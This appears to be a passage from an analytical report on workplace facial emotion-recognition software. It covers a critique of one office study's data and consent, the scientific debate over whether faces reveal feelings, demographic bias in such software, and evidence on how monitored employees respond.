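The software can assign some anger to a face that it labels neutral, so the average probability of 0.194 for "angry" doesn't mean that 19.4% of faces looked angry. This is also how the average could be so high while the main labels agreed with human coders 88.2% of the time.

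Sun argues that the software wrongly detects anger in neutral Asian faces because its developers calibrated it to Western training data. As evidence, Sun compares the office average for anger, 0.194, with a share of about 0.05 for angry faces in FER2013 and AffectNet, two common training datasets. That share is too low for both datasets. *EmoNeXt* (El Boudouri and Bohi, 2025) reports 4,953 angry faces among FER2013's 35,887 images, or 13.8%, and *Facial Expression Recognition with Deep Learning* (2020) gives the same count. In *AffectNet*, anger accounts for 28,130 of the roughly 314,000 images in the same seven categories, or about 9%. The office average is therefore about 1.4 times the share in FER2013 and twice the share in AffectNet, rather than four times, as Sun's figure implies.

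Neither dataset is a good guide to how often office workers look angry. The AffectNet researchers found their images by searching the web for phrases such as "furious young lady". The share of angry faces in such a collection depends on the search terms and on what people had put online.

The coders' labels are better evidence. Sun used the 1,000 hand-labelled frames to bring the software's probabilities closer to the coders' judgements, and the average probability for anger fell from 0.194 to 0.061. This suggests that the software overestimated anger in this office, assigning about three times as much as the coders saw.

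The paper doesn't show that Western training data caused the error. Sun says the software had been fine-tuned (given extra training by its developers) on Asian faces. That training may have been too limited to correct the problem, but the paper doesn't test this. It also doesn't compare the employees with people of other ethnicities filmed by the same cameras, which would be the obvious way to look for ethnic bias.

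Other explanations are possible. The cameras filmed people from above while they were concentrating, and the diary study of technology workers found that software can mistake an unusual head angle or concentration for a bad mood. Individuals' average anger scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.36, and the people with high scores tended to have downturned mouths or thick brows. Since three people supplied more than half of the readings, their features could have raised the overall average considerably. Studies that compare groups directly are better evidence of ethnic bias.

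The error, whatever its cause, could affect other results. Sun used the software's probabilities to sort employees' days into six recurring states. The most negative, "Hostile", lasted 18.5 days on average, while "Joyful" lasted three. Sun calls this difference the most striking finding in the dataset and interprets it as slow recovery from negative states. But if the software classifies an employee's brows as angry, she could remain in the "Hostile" state for weeks regardless of her mood.

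Comparing each person with her own usual readings, as Sun recommends, would remove much of this error, but it would not undo the impression made on a manager who had already seen "Hostile" next to an employee's name.

### Consent from people who were already under surveillance

The company started its monitoring programme, which it described as a well-being programme, before the research began. It told employees about the programme when it hired them and again at the start of each year, explaining what data it collected, how to opt out and whom to contact. It also told them that it could use the data for internal management as well as anonymised research.

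Employees signed a consent form each year and could withdraw at any time. Sun says that signing was never a condition of employment and that nobody suffered for refusing. These arrangements are better than a single signature on a contract, but it would be hard to verify that nobody suffered for refusing. An employee who lost a promotion might never learn why, and those who feared for their jobs had good reason to sign and not complain.

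Sun excluded people who declined to take part, but the four ceiling cameras probably still filmed them, because such cameras cannot easily avoid someone at a desk in the middle of the room. Sun also left out records from each new employee's first four weeks, because people on probation are especially vulnerable to pressure. But Sun later repeated some analyses with those records included, so the system had analysed the new employees' faces and kept the results.

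The university's ethics board exempted the study from full review, partly because it judged that the research added little risk beyond that of the monitoring already in place. By that reasoning, the more a company already monitors its staff, the easier it is to justify studying them. The board also noted that no employment decision depended on the study's results. However, the company could still use its own readings for the "internal management" mentioned in the notice.

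Sun divides the data into four levels of sensitivity:

| Data | How long the project keeps them |
|---|---|
| Original video | 30 days |
| Cropped faces and the templates used to identify people | 90 days |
| Emotion probabilities for each reading | Up to five years after the project ends |
| Less detailed data under random identifiers | Permanently |

The video and the cropped faces never leave the company. The public sample covers five people for two weeks each. Researchers who want more must apply to a committee of three: Sun, the company's data-protection officer and one outside academic. The terms forbid researchers to identify participants or use the data for employment decisions. These limits on outsiders are sensible, but the employer has the most power over the people in the videos.

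The paper is less clear about what the least sensitive level contains. Sun describes it as hourly averages, but the list of files includes one with 725,676 separate readings whose times are only rounded to the hour.

The privacy test is also weaker than it appears. It uses k-anonymity, which normally means that every combination of identifying details in a dataset matches at least k people. Sun reports a minimum k of 8. But the combination in this test included each person's random identifier, so every group contained only one person's data. The 8 therefore seems to be a number of readings, not people. For a different combination of details, including job role and employment status, the first version reported a minimum of 3.

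The person most likely to identify an employee is a colleague. Someone who remembers that a teammate joined in March 2022 and left the following summer could look for an identifier with those dates and then see months of that person's "anger" and "sadness" scores. Removing names gives little protection against this in an office of 49 people.

The two versions also draw different lessons from the project. In the first, Sun hoped to show that continuous emotion monitoring could be ethical and effective in small teams, but also warned of misuse. In the revision, Sun argues against unrestricted monitoring of employees' facial emotions and acknowledges that no ethics review can fully remove the imbalance of power between employer and employee. Sun also accepts that publishing the research lends the original surveillance some legitimacy. One alternative Sun suggests is to send employees short questions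 during the day, with their consent each time. Unlike the cameras, this would record what employees say they feel.

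## Does a face at work show what a person feels?

A face gives some information about what a person feels, but usually too little to judge one employee's feelings at one moment. Psychologists disagree about how strong the link is and why it varies so much. This matters to anyone buying software to monitor employees' emotions, because a program that labelled every expression correctly would still be wrong about an employee's feelings whenever her face didn't match them.

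### Two views of expression

Most facial-expression software relies on the ideas of the American psychologist Paul Ekman. He proposed that people everywhere express happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise with the same facial movements. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* traces a similar list of six to Charles Darwin. In this "basic-emotion" view, the typical expression of anger is lowered brows, wide eyes and tightened lips.

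Ekman's successors accept that some angry people narrow their eyes instead. They explain larger departures by display rules (social norms about which feelings to show) and by people's efforts to control their emotions. Dacher Keltner, a leading researcher in this tradition, co-wrote in 2017 that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with an emotion. But *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) points out that the developers of several recognition tools took the link between feeling and expression for granted.

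In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence and accepted that faces carry information, but argued that its meaning depends heavily on the person and the situation. They rejected the idea that a scowl identifies anger as a fingerprint identifies a person. In their view, variation is part of the emotion itself. An angry person trying to overcome an obstacle may scowl on one occasion and smile on another, depending on which is more useful.

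For an employer, the two views differ less than they seem to, because under either one a camera can record a calm face when an employee is angry. If Ekman's successors are right, anger has a typical expression, but employees often hide it from their managers because workplaces have strong display rules (norms about which emotions to show). If Barrett and colleagues are right, there may be no typical expression to hide.

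### Reliability, specificity and generality

Barrett and colleagues used three main criteria to test the link between facial expressions and emotions. Reliability is how often the expected expression appears when someone has the emotion, and specificity is how rarely it appears when they don't. Generality is whether both hold across studies, situations and cultures. A fourth criterion, validity, requires independent evidence that the person really has the emotion. This evidence is hard to get because no measurement of the body or brain reliably identifies an emotion, so most researchers rely on asking people what they feel.

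The review counts reliability of 70% to 90% as strong evidence and 20% to 39% as weak. It cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary) of 76 studies covering 4,487 people. The expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11% to 35% across individual emotions.

Published figures for how often people scowl when angry vary. Barrett gave about 25% in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30%, and Scientific American's *Darwin Was Wrong* gives about 35%. The 35% figure includes partial scowls, which may explain some of the difference. Even if that figure is right, people don't scowl in about two-thirds of their angry episodes.

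Specificity is harder to judge, because most studies don't report how often people make an expression without having the emotion. In a made-up example, an employee is angry during 5% of her time at work. She scowls in 30% of her angry moments and in 10% of the others, because she also scowls when she concentrates. In 1,000 moments, she would scowl 15 times in anger and 95 times for other reasons. Software that detected all 110 scowls and reported each one as anger would be wrong in 86% of its reports and would miss 35 of her 50 angry moments.

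How much people agree on the emotion a face shows depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. When people choose from a short list of emotions, they label the most widely used expression photographs correctly about 80% of the time, according to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*. Agreement falls when they use their own words. Among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in northern Tanzania, 44% of answers described a smiling face as happy and 65% described a scowling face as angry. The Hadza also often used "angry" for frowning and gasping faces. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in a face. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Ekman associated with fear.

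Short lists of emotions can also hide other meanings of a facial expression. When experimenters used stories about determination or puzzlement instead of anger, people matched scowling faces to those states. Expression software with the usual seven labels has none for "concentrating", so it must assign an absorbed employee's scowl to another label.

### Later evidence and replies

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) updated the evidence with three meta-analyses in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* When people felt an emotion, they showed the full predicted expression about 13% of the time, and a full or partial one 23% of the time. In the third analysis, the average correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how intense the predicted expression was came to 0.30.

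A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, arguing that the link is up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. This is a fair point about psychology, where many real effects are small, but it is less helpful to an employer who wants to know how one person feels.

If the correlation is 0.30, software that measured the predicted expression perfectly would account for about 9% of the variation in reported feeling. If expression and reported feeling both follow a bell curve, the software could correctly identify whether someone felt more or less of an emotion than usual about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true link may be somewhat stronger, since errors in self-reports lower the correlation. Software that uses other facial movements might also account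 for more of the variation.

The blog post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* explains well why the dispute continues. If the correlation between facial expressions and emotions is above 0 but below 1, faces show something about emotion but not everything. Each side can therefore treat the same result as a victory over an extreme version of the other's view.

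Alan Cowen, Keltner and their colleagues defend expression research in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024). They analysed 45,231 videos of people reacting to emotional clips, mainly in North America, Europe and Japan. They used a neural network to find any facial pattern that helped predict what people reported feeling, rather than assuming six fixed expressions, and identified 12 separate dimensions of expression. Many movements had similar meanings across the three regions, although their intensity differed in Japan.

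This is strong evidence that faces carry more information than the six classic expressions suggest. But Cowen and his colleagues also found very large differences between individuals, so a pattern that appears across tens of thousands of reactions may still be too weak to judge what one person feels. Their participants were also reacting to clips chosen to be emotional, while an office worker may spend an hour on a spreadsheet. Cowen founded Hume AI, which sells software for measuring emotional expression, so he has a commercial interest in the result.

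Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports caution about reading feelings from faces. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), people rode in a simulated automated car that drove abruptly and met a crossing pedestrian. The event made participants uncomfortable, but 15 of the 24 whose faces the researchers could analyse stayed neutral throughout. Eight of the nine who reacted visibly showed a happy expression. The researchers checked the footage and found that the software had not missed any obvious reactions, so it had labelled the faces correctly even though they didn't show what people felt.

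In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), 20 people each talked to a voice assistant twice and said how they felt. When they reported feeling attentive, the software labelled their faces as disgusted in five out of eight cases (62.5%). Its overall accuracy was 23.8%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Based on the reported counts, that is 5 correct readings out of 21, only one or two more than expected from guessing.

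Pleasant feelings seem easier to detect than unpleasant ones, at least in some settings. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, people watched videos that evoked joy or sadness. Positive expression scores correlated strongly with reported joy in both men and women, but negative scores did not correlate significantly with reported sadness. This is a problem for a well-being programme, which presumably exists mainly to find unhappy people. Nor do expression scores always match pleasant feelings. In *Visual Harmony and Complexity Shape Subjective Judgments More than Detectable Overt Attention*, a study of 40 people looking at images, the software's "happy" score was unrelated to how pleasant they found the images.

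### Concentration, courtesy and the camera

People at work have many reasons to make an expression that doesn't match their mood. One is concentration, which the technology workers in the diary study gave as the explanation when the software had labelled them as unhappy. This could bias the scores as well as add random error. PERMA counts absorption in work as part of well-being, so if absorbed employees scowl, software that treats scowls as a bad sign will give lower scores to some of the most engaged people.

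Emotional labour causes the opposite error. After studying flight attendants, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term in 1983 for managing one's feelings and how one shows them as part of a job. She distinguished surface acting, where a worker fakes the expression, from deep acting, where she tries to feel what the job requires. Even if the software labels both faces correctly, a receptionist who fakes a smile for eight hours may get a higher happiness score than a contented accountant in a back office.

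Even when a job doesn't require smiling, whether people smile often depends on the company they are in. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won matches. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second showed a "Duchenne smile", which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the lips and which many psychologists have treated as a sign of real happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted this smile better than reported happiness did. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* cites an experiment in which a frustrating task made participants smile, as did a delightful one.

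Politeness towards people in authority starts early. In one experiment, an adult gave preschool children a beautifully wrapped present that contained something like a broken pair of sunglasses. The children smiled and thanked the adult, although many looked down, slumped and complained about the object. Adults have had decades more practice, so an employee may also smile and thank her manager for a disappointing pay rise.

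Employees can also smile more for the camera if they know that software counts smiles. Checking for the raised cheeks of a Duchenne smile won't reliably expose them, because people can make that smile on purpose when they aren't happy. A company that introduces such software might then see its happiness scores rise even if employees feel no happier.

Software also learns partly from posed faces. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined 761 images from AffectNet and RAF-DB, two widely used training sets that are supposed to show natural expressions. They judged 40.9% of the images to be posed, a rough estimate. It could be too high because they counted people who looked straight at the camera in bright artificial light as posing, or too low because they treated smiles with raised cheeks as genuine.

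Spontaneous facial expressions are often fainter than acted ones. Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova (2026), in *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, cite a test in which the commercial program FaceReader identified 88% of expressions in two standard collections. Such programs often miss the weak movements in spontaneous expressions and label too many faces as neutral. Electrodes on the skin can detect some muscle activity that the software misses, so part of the problem is that feelings can produce movements too small for a camera to detect.

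### Looking away and looking down

Gaze and head position are at least as ambiguous as facial expressions. Barrett and colleagues reproduce a published chart of expressions in which a lowered head with lowered eyes means shame, a raised head with lowered eyes means pride, and drooping eyelids with a tilted head mean boredom. By this chart, an employee reading notes on her desk would appear ashamed, and would appear proud if she then raised her chin to read a laptop through the lower part of her varifocal glasses.

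Looking away can be a sign of effort. In experiments published in 1998, the psychologist Arthur Glenberg and his colleagues found that people looked away more often when questions were harder. They also answered better with their eyes closed than when they had to look at the experimenter. An employee who looks at the ceiling before answering a question in a meeting may be thinking hard about it.

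| What the camera records | Possible label | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes turned away from the speaker | Inattention | Thinking, a second screen, discomfort with eye contact |
| Head and eyes lowered | Shame or lack of interest | Writing notes, neck pain, reading a document |
| Eyelids low, head tilted | Boredom | A night shift, medication, a naturally drooping eyelid |
| Head raised, eyes lowered | Pride | Varifocal glasses, a low laptop |

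Some of these ambiguities are easy to resolve. If the software is given the location of an employee's second screen, it can stop counting glances at that screen as distraction. Other ambiguities depend on private facts, such as a disability or a sleepless night, that an employee may not want to explain to her employer. Software can also fail to read expressions when people look down, which is partly why the driving study had to exclude some participants.

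### From a moment's feeling to well-being

Inferring well-being from a person's momentary feelings is a larger step than inferring those feelings from their expressions, because well-being also includes judgements that may have little to do with current mood. A nurse may feel sad after a patient dies and still find her work deeply meaningful.

Errors compound when expression is used to infer momentary feeling, and momentary feeling is used to infer well-being. Suppose the first pair has a correlation of 0.30 and the second, as an assumption for illustration, has a correlation of 0.50 over a month. If expression is related to well-being only through momentary feeling, their correlation is 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. A perfect reading of expression at one moment would then account for only about 2% of the variance in well-being. It could correctly sort people into the happier and unhappier halves of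 the company about 55% of the time.

Measuring for longer would help with the second step, but not when someone's expression differs from her feelings in the same way every day, as the receptionist's does.

### Whose faces does software misread?

Errors are more serious if they fall mainly on certain groups. In 2018, Lauren Rhue compared how two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, labelled about 400 photographs of professional basketball players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as their smiles widened.

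Rhue's study was an important early warning, but it compared only two racial groups in one unusual profession, and both services have changed since. Khan and Stinson tested more groups. They used FairFace, a collection of photographs labelled with each person's race as observers perceived it, to test two research models, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB. They sampled 2,650 of the models' predictions, then counted how many of the faces labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were really smiling or neutral.

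| Perceived race | Smiling | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

The two columns together show that, among faces with negative labels, about 56% of the white faces were smiling or neutral, compared with 84% of the Black faces and 89% of the Indian faces. The gap in neutral faces was statistically significant for every group, but the gap in smiling faces was not for Latino people. The neutral column probably matters more for office workers, whose faces are mostly neutral.

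These percentages depend partly on how often people in each group were smiling in the photographs, so they are not error rates for each group. If one group smiles more, a larger share of its negative labels will fall on smiling faces, even if the software misreads a smile equally often in both groups. Khan and Stinson assume that the shares would be equal without bias, which isn't necessarily true. Their results are still a good reason to suspect bias, and stronger evidence than the "angry" readings from the Chinese office, which had no comparison group. Only 4% of the training images they sampled showed people with the darkest skin tones, which may partly explain the difference.

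Software may also learn stereotypes about men and women from its training images. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) analysed a huge public collection of images from the web. Men were over-represented among faces labelled as angry or disgusted, and women among those labelled as happy. Differences by race were subtle and depended on the model used. Because software supplied the labels, some of these patterns may come from that software rather than the images. A model trained on the collection could learn them in either case.

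The evidence on whether accuracy differs between men and women is mixed. Eugenia Kim and colleagues tested four commercial emotion-recognition systems in 2019 and 2020 on photographs of young, middle-aged and older adults. They found little or no difference between the sexes, but all four systems were most accurate for young adults and least accurate for older ones. One reason could be that wrinkles and sagging skin change how a face looks at rest. A company that uses such software would get less reliable scores for its oldest employees.

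The differences in intensity between Japan and the other regions suggest that culture also affects how strongly people express emotion. A multinational company that used one threshold for a "strong" smile could therefore rank its offices by local habits of expression rather than by how happy people were.

Evidence on disability comes mostly from studies of people's faces rather than tests of software. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dominic Trevisan and colleagues found that autistic people made facial expressions less often and for shorter periods than others, and were less likely to mimic other people's expressions. Software trained mainly on people who aren't autistic could easily label an autistic employee's face as neutral when she is delighted. Barrett and colleagues also found at best weak evidence that people who have been blind since birth make the predicted expressions.

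Facial paralysis can prevent someone from making the movements that software is designed to detect. Bell's palsy, for example, can make one side of the face droop for weeks or months, and software could score the lowered corner of the mouth as sadness. Human observers make similar mistakes. In a 2014 study by the psychologist Kathleen Bogart and her colleagues, observers rated people with severe facial paralysis as less happy than people with mild paralysis. They gave higher ratings to those who expressed more through their voice and body, but a program that analyses only faces would miss those cues.

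Accuracy figures can also hide unequal performance when researchers leave out people whose expressions the software can't read. The driving study excluded people whose glasses or skin tone kept the software from detecting their expressions reliably.

### Microsoft's withdrawal

Microsoft once used the basic-emotion view in its marketing. Barrett and colleagues quote its website, where the company described emotions such as anger and contempt as "understood to be cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would remove emotion inference from its Face service, along with estimates of attributes such as age and gender. It closed these features to new customers immediately and gave existing customers until June 2023 to stop using them.

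Microsoft based its decision on concerns from experts inside and outside the company, who had pointed out that scientists did not agree on a definition of emotion, that inferences might not hold across uses, regions and groups of people, and that the technology raised privacy concerns. The company also warned that such features could lead to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. It kept the technology for some accessibility uses, including Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to people who are blind or have low vision.

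Microsoft stopped selling the product even though it had the money and data to improve it. This doesn't settle the scientific question, since the company also had a reputation to protect. In 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expressed similar doubts, describing inferring workers' emotional states as "scientifically questionable".

### Could context and personal baselines help?

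Defenders of emotion software can accept most of this criticism and argue that it applies to crude systems. A better system would learn how each person normally looks, take account of what she is doing, and combine her facial movements with other signals. Barrett and colleagues themselves recommend research that measures individuals in many situations and combines facial movements with posture, voice, gaze and bodily changes, because weak signals may be informative together.

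Personal baselines have some experimental support. Shepelenko and colleagues showed 88 people pictures of dogs and invited them to donate money. Subtracting the software's reading of each person's expression just before a picture appeared brought its readings closer to what people said they felt and strengthened the link between the readings and donations. Covering part of the face with electrodes weakened the software's results.

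An experimenter can measure a person's face in the seconds before a picture appears, but offices rarely have such a clear starting point, because nobody knows exactly when an employee starts to worry about a deadline. Software can instead build a baseline over several months, but if an employee was already miserable while it was learning her usual expression, it will treat her misery as normal.

Context matters when people judge faces. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderately reliable and specific expressions. Viewers judged the faces differently when they also read the scenarios. Software can use context too. In the diary study of technology workers, adding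 data on typing and posture improved its agreement with what people reported.

In the driving study, a model that used the car's movements and the rider's skin conductance, but no facial data, predicted fairly well how unsafe people felt. This supports using context and bodily signals, but leaves open what facial data would add.

People's words may also indicate what they feel. In the voice-assistant study, an analysis of people's words matched their reported emotion in 45% of conversations, far more often than the analysis of their faces did. But 12 of its 18 correct answers were "happiness", and the assistant had steered half of the conversations towards that emotion. Guessing "happiness" every time would have been right in 35% of all conversations.

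Bodily signals are ambiguous too. Barrett and colleagues note that skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and that patterns that distinguish emotions in one study often don't appear in the next. Adding a wristband to a camera therefore won't necessarily reveal which emotion someone feels.

Combining several signals helps more when they provide different information. Suppose that an employee's face, voice and wristband readings each have a correlation of 0.30 with how pleasant she feels. If the three signals are unrelated to each other, the best combination has a correlation of 0.52 with her feelings, and software using it could correctly judge whether she feels better or worse than average about 67% of the time. If each pair of signals has a correlation of 0.50, the combined correlation is only 0.37, and the software would be right about 62% of the time. The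 second case may be more realistic in a call centre, where someone who forces a smile for a rude customer is also likely to force a cheerful voice.

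## How do employees respond to being monitored?

Most Americans oppose software that analyses employees' facial expressions, and workers who have experienced it describe guarding their faces and worrying about their jobs. Research on electronic monitoring in general suggests that it makes people slightly more stressed and does little to improve their performance. Polls and interviews can show what people think, fear or have experienced, but measuring how much monitoring changes employees' moods requires comparing monitored people with similar unmonitored ones.

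### What do Americans think of it?

*AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 US adults, conducted from 12 to 18 December 2022 with a panel that Pew recruits by random sampling of home addresses. Respondents were far more opposed to the analysis of facial expressions than to other uses of the same technology.

| Employer's use | Favour | Oppose |
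|---|---|---|
| Face recognition to analyse employees' facial expressions | 9% | 70% |
| Face recognition to track how often workers take breaks | 25% | 52% |
| Face recognition to track attendance | 45% | 35% |
| AI to monitor driving on company trips | 43% | 34% |

Most of the rest were unsure. More people favoured than opposed face recognition for attendance, so the objection seems to be less to the technology than to how employers would use it. The think tank ITIF still relied on these figures in August 2026. Its *Stop Blaming Facial Recognition for Workplace Surveillance* (2026) compares an attendance scan to showing an ID card at the gate. ITIF is defending the technology, but it is right that checking who someone is differs from inferring what they feel.

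As Rainie and colleagues describe it, the survey question includes no reason why the employer analyses expressions. Some opponents might accept a well-being programme in which only the employee saw her results. Only 14% of respondents had heard a lot about face recognition at work, so many were also judging something unfamiliar.

In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of face recognition in the workplace*, 73% of respondents thought that employers' software would definitely or probably misinterpret workers' expressions. Opposition to expression analysis was higher among people working for pay than among those who were not working for pay, and higher among White adults than among Black or Hispanic adults.

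A more recent US survey found a similar difference. *Feeling unheard*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes results for a 2025 conference in which people of colour were generally more comfortable with emotion AI than white people, though not in job interviews or public spaces. This is not evidence that the software treats them better. In the tests described earlier, negative labels on Black faces were more likely than those on white faces to be given to people who were smiling or neutral.

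### Workers who have experienced it

*Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) is based on interviews of about 90 minutes each with 15 US workers between June and October 2021. Six said their employer used technology to infer their feelings or other inner states. The other nine imagined that a form of monitoring they already knew, such as a security camera, could also detect emotions. To avoid attracting mainly opponents, the researchers recruited people who knew about workplace monitoring in general. They also avoided the words "AI" and "surveillance" unless a participant used them first.

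One of the six was a teacher whose employer analysed her face and voice during remote lessons. She said she had to control her expressions so that the software wouldn't reveal stress or her disagreement with an automated lesson plan. Her employer used the results to "coach" teachers and warned that those who didn't express themselves the right way might not be rehired.

A customer service representative said that software prompted her to smile more when it rated her as not perky enough. She had to stay upbeat even with customers who were openly racist towards her, and she found the monitoring exhausting. Her job already involved emotional labour, but her employer now used software to check that she kept it up throughout each conversation.

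Roemmich and colleagues introduce the term "emotional privacy" for control over what others know about one's feelings. Emotional labour can protect this privacy, because an employee who looks calm while she is angry keeps the anger to herself. Software marketed as detecting the anger threatens that protection. It can do so even if it doesn't work, because an employee who believes it can detect her feelings will guard her face anyway.

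Better accuracy would not resolve every objection. One participant, a social worker, accepted staff surveys because she could choose what to tell her employer, but she objected to software that inferred the same information. Developers promote cameras partly because they save employees the effort of answering questions, but for her the effort was worth it to keep that choice.

Some participants felt pressure to change their feelings as well as their facial expressions, which is close to what Hochschild called deep acting. The teacher said she didn't feel allowed to be angry, even when teenagers insulted her, because a visible lapse could lead to an investigation.

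In other accounts, monitoring affected people's jobs. A call-centre worker said a colleague's performance review had used video-based emotion tracking and other data to suggest that the colleague was dissatisfied, and that managers then questioned whether the colleague was suited to the role. A healthcare aide described a colleague who felt forced to reveal her pregnancy to explain her negative readings. The employer told this colleague to improve or quit, and she eventually left.

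An audit manager who had no experience of the software thought that emotion data could help a company "build a case" against an employee it already wanted to dismiss, which supports these fears. A manufacturing team leader was more hopeful about safety, because detecting fatigue might prevent accidents around dangerous machinery. But people often misread her resting face as upset, and she expected software to make the same mistake.

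These interviews are good evidence of how emotion monitoring can affect people, but not of how often it does. Three of the six participants with experience of it worked in customer service, where employers already expect cheerfulness. The researchers also relied on participants' descriptions of the software, and the stories about the performance review and the pregnancy came from colleagues of the people involved.

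### What would people expect?

In *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues analysed written answers from 395 US adults. Of these, 289 came from a sample balanced by age, sex and race. The researchers added the other 106 to include more people of colour, gender minorities and people with experience of mental illness.

Participants rated how comfortable they would be with 28 imagined uses of emotion software at work, half using speech or writing and half using images of the face. They then described any benefits and risks in their own words. About 32% saw no benefit to themselves. The table gives the share who raised each main topic.

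| Possible benefit | Share | Possible harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More awareness and support from employers | 30.6% | Loss of privacy | 50.9% |
| Earlier detection of health problems | 15.9% | Inaccurate readings | 36% |
| Help with workload and performance | 15.4% | Unjust decisions about jobs, pay or promotion | 33.4% |
| A safer workplace | 10.9% | Bias against particular groups | 15.9% |
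| Less biased decisions | 3% | Worse performance at work | 8.1% |

Participants often hoped for specific benefits. One thought software might detect a relapse of obsessive-compulsive disorder early enough for them to act on it. Another hoped it would alert his employer when he was burnt out. The second benefit would require both accurate software and an employer willing to reduce his workload.

Participants worried that an employer who learned about an employee's mental health problem would deny them a promotion or dismiss them instead of helping. One wrote that knowing she was being analysed would itself harm her mental health.

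About 7.6% said they would change their behaviour or feelings to suit the software. One employee wrote that she would "fake a smile or otherwise try to fool the software". A disabled participant expected to hide their natural behaviour even when alone in their office, which would leave them distracted and less productive. Another 3.5% said they would refuse, for example by quitting or turning down a job.

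These percentages count people who thought of a topic and wrote it down. Many who didn't mention faking a smile might say they would if asked directly, so 7.6% is probably a poor estimate of how many would do it. The questionnaire may also have made benefits easier to think of, because the imagined uses included helpful purposes such as early diagnosis but named no harms. Even so, almost a third could see no benefit.

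People other than employees also have doubts. In *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom*, Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues (2023) interviewed 33 people about technology that collects data on workers' well-being without asking them questions. The interviewees included people who could influence whether an organisation adopted such technology, people who built AI systems, and workers who might supply the data. They were shown four storyboards of possible uses. The study covered workplace sensing in general, so its results are not specific to cameras.

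Participants worried that managers would reuse the data in ways that harmed the workers it was meant to help. They also disagreed with the technology's definitions of well-being. An employee who enjoys quiet concentration, for example, might not want software to treat a more talkative team as healthier. Kawakami and colleagues recommend that organisations create worker-centred policies and give people ways to refuse the technology. Like Corvite and colleagues, they studied what people expected to happen, and the actual effects could be better or worse.

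### Measured effects on stress and performance

Two meta-analyses combine earlier studies of electronic monitoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covers 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covers 70 samples. The table gives the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome. A positive correlation for stress means that monitored people were more stressed.

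| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Performance | 0.05 | −0.01 |

These effects are small. If the monitored and unmonitored groups were equal in size and stress followed a bell curve in both, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker was more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 61% of the time. With a correlation of 0.11, this would fall to about 56%, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference.

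Monitoring is most consistently correlated with stress, and the larger estimate has a 95% confidence interval (the margin of error) of 0.15 to 0.23. For job satisfaction, Ravid and colleagues' interval runs from −0.12 to 0.08, which is compatible with the small decrease that Siegel and colleagues found. Monitoring also had a correlation of 0.34 with employees feeling that their privacy had been invaded, but that figure comes from only four samples and could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

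Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and performance on assigned tasks. They found none with contextual performance, which includes helping colleagues and other useful behaviour outside those tasks. Monitored employees may work a little harder on what the employer measures without contributing more in other ways.

Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting a company's resources or doing less work than agreed. Some employees may retaliate against monitoring that they see as a sign of distrust. In studies without random assignment, counterproductive behaviour could also lead to monitoring, because companies with more misconduct have more reason to monitor their staff.

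The two analyses draw on the same field of research and probably share many studies, so they aren't independent confirmations. König, who worked on the second analysis, reviewed the evidence again and found little to suggest that electronic surveillance improves performance, as WFTV reported in October 2026.

Most of this evidence concerns other kinds of monitoring, such as tracking computer use, calls or location. Ravid and colleagues finished searching for studies in December 2019, and their figures are from a preliminary version of the analysis. The journal version is *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023).

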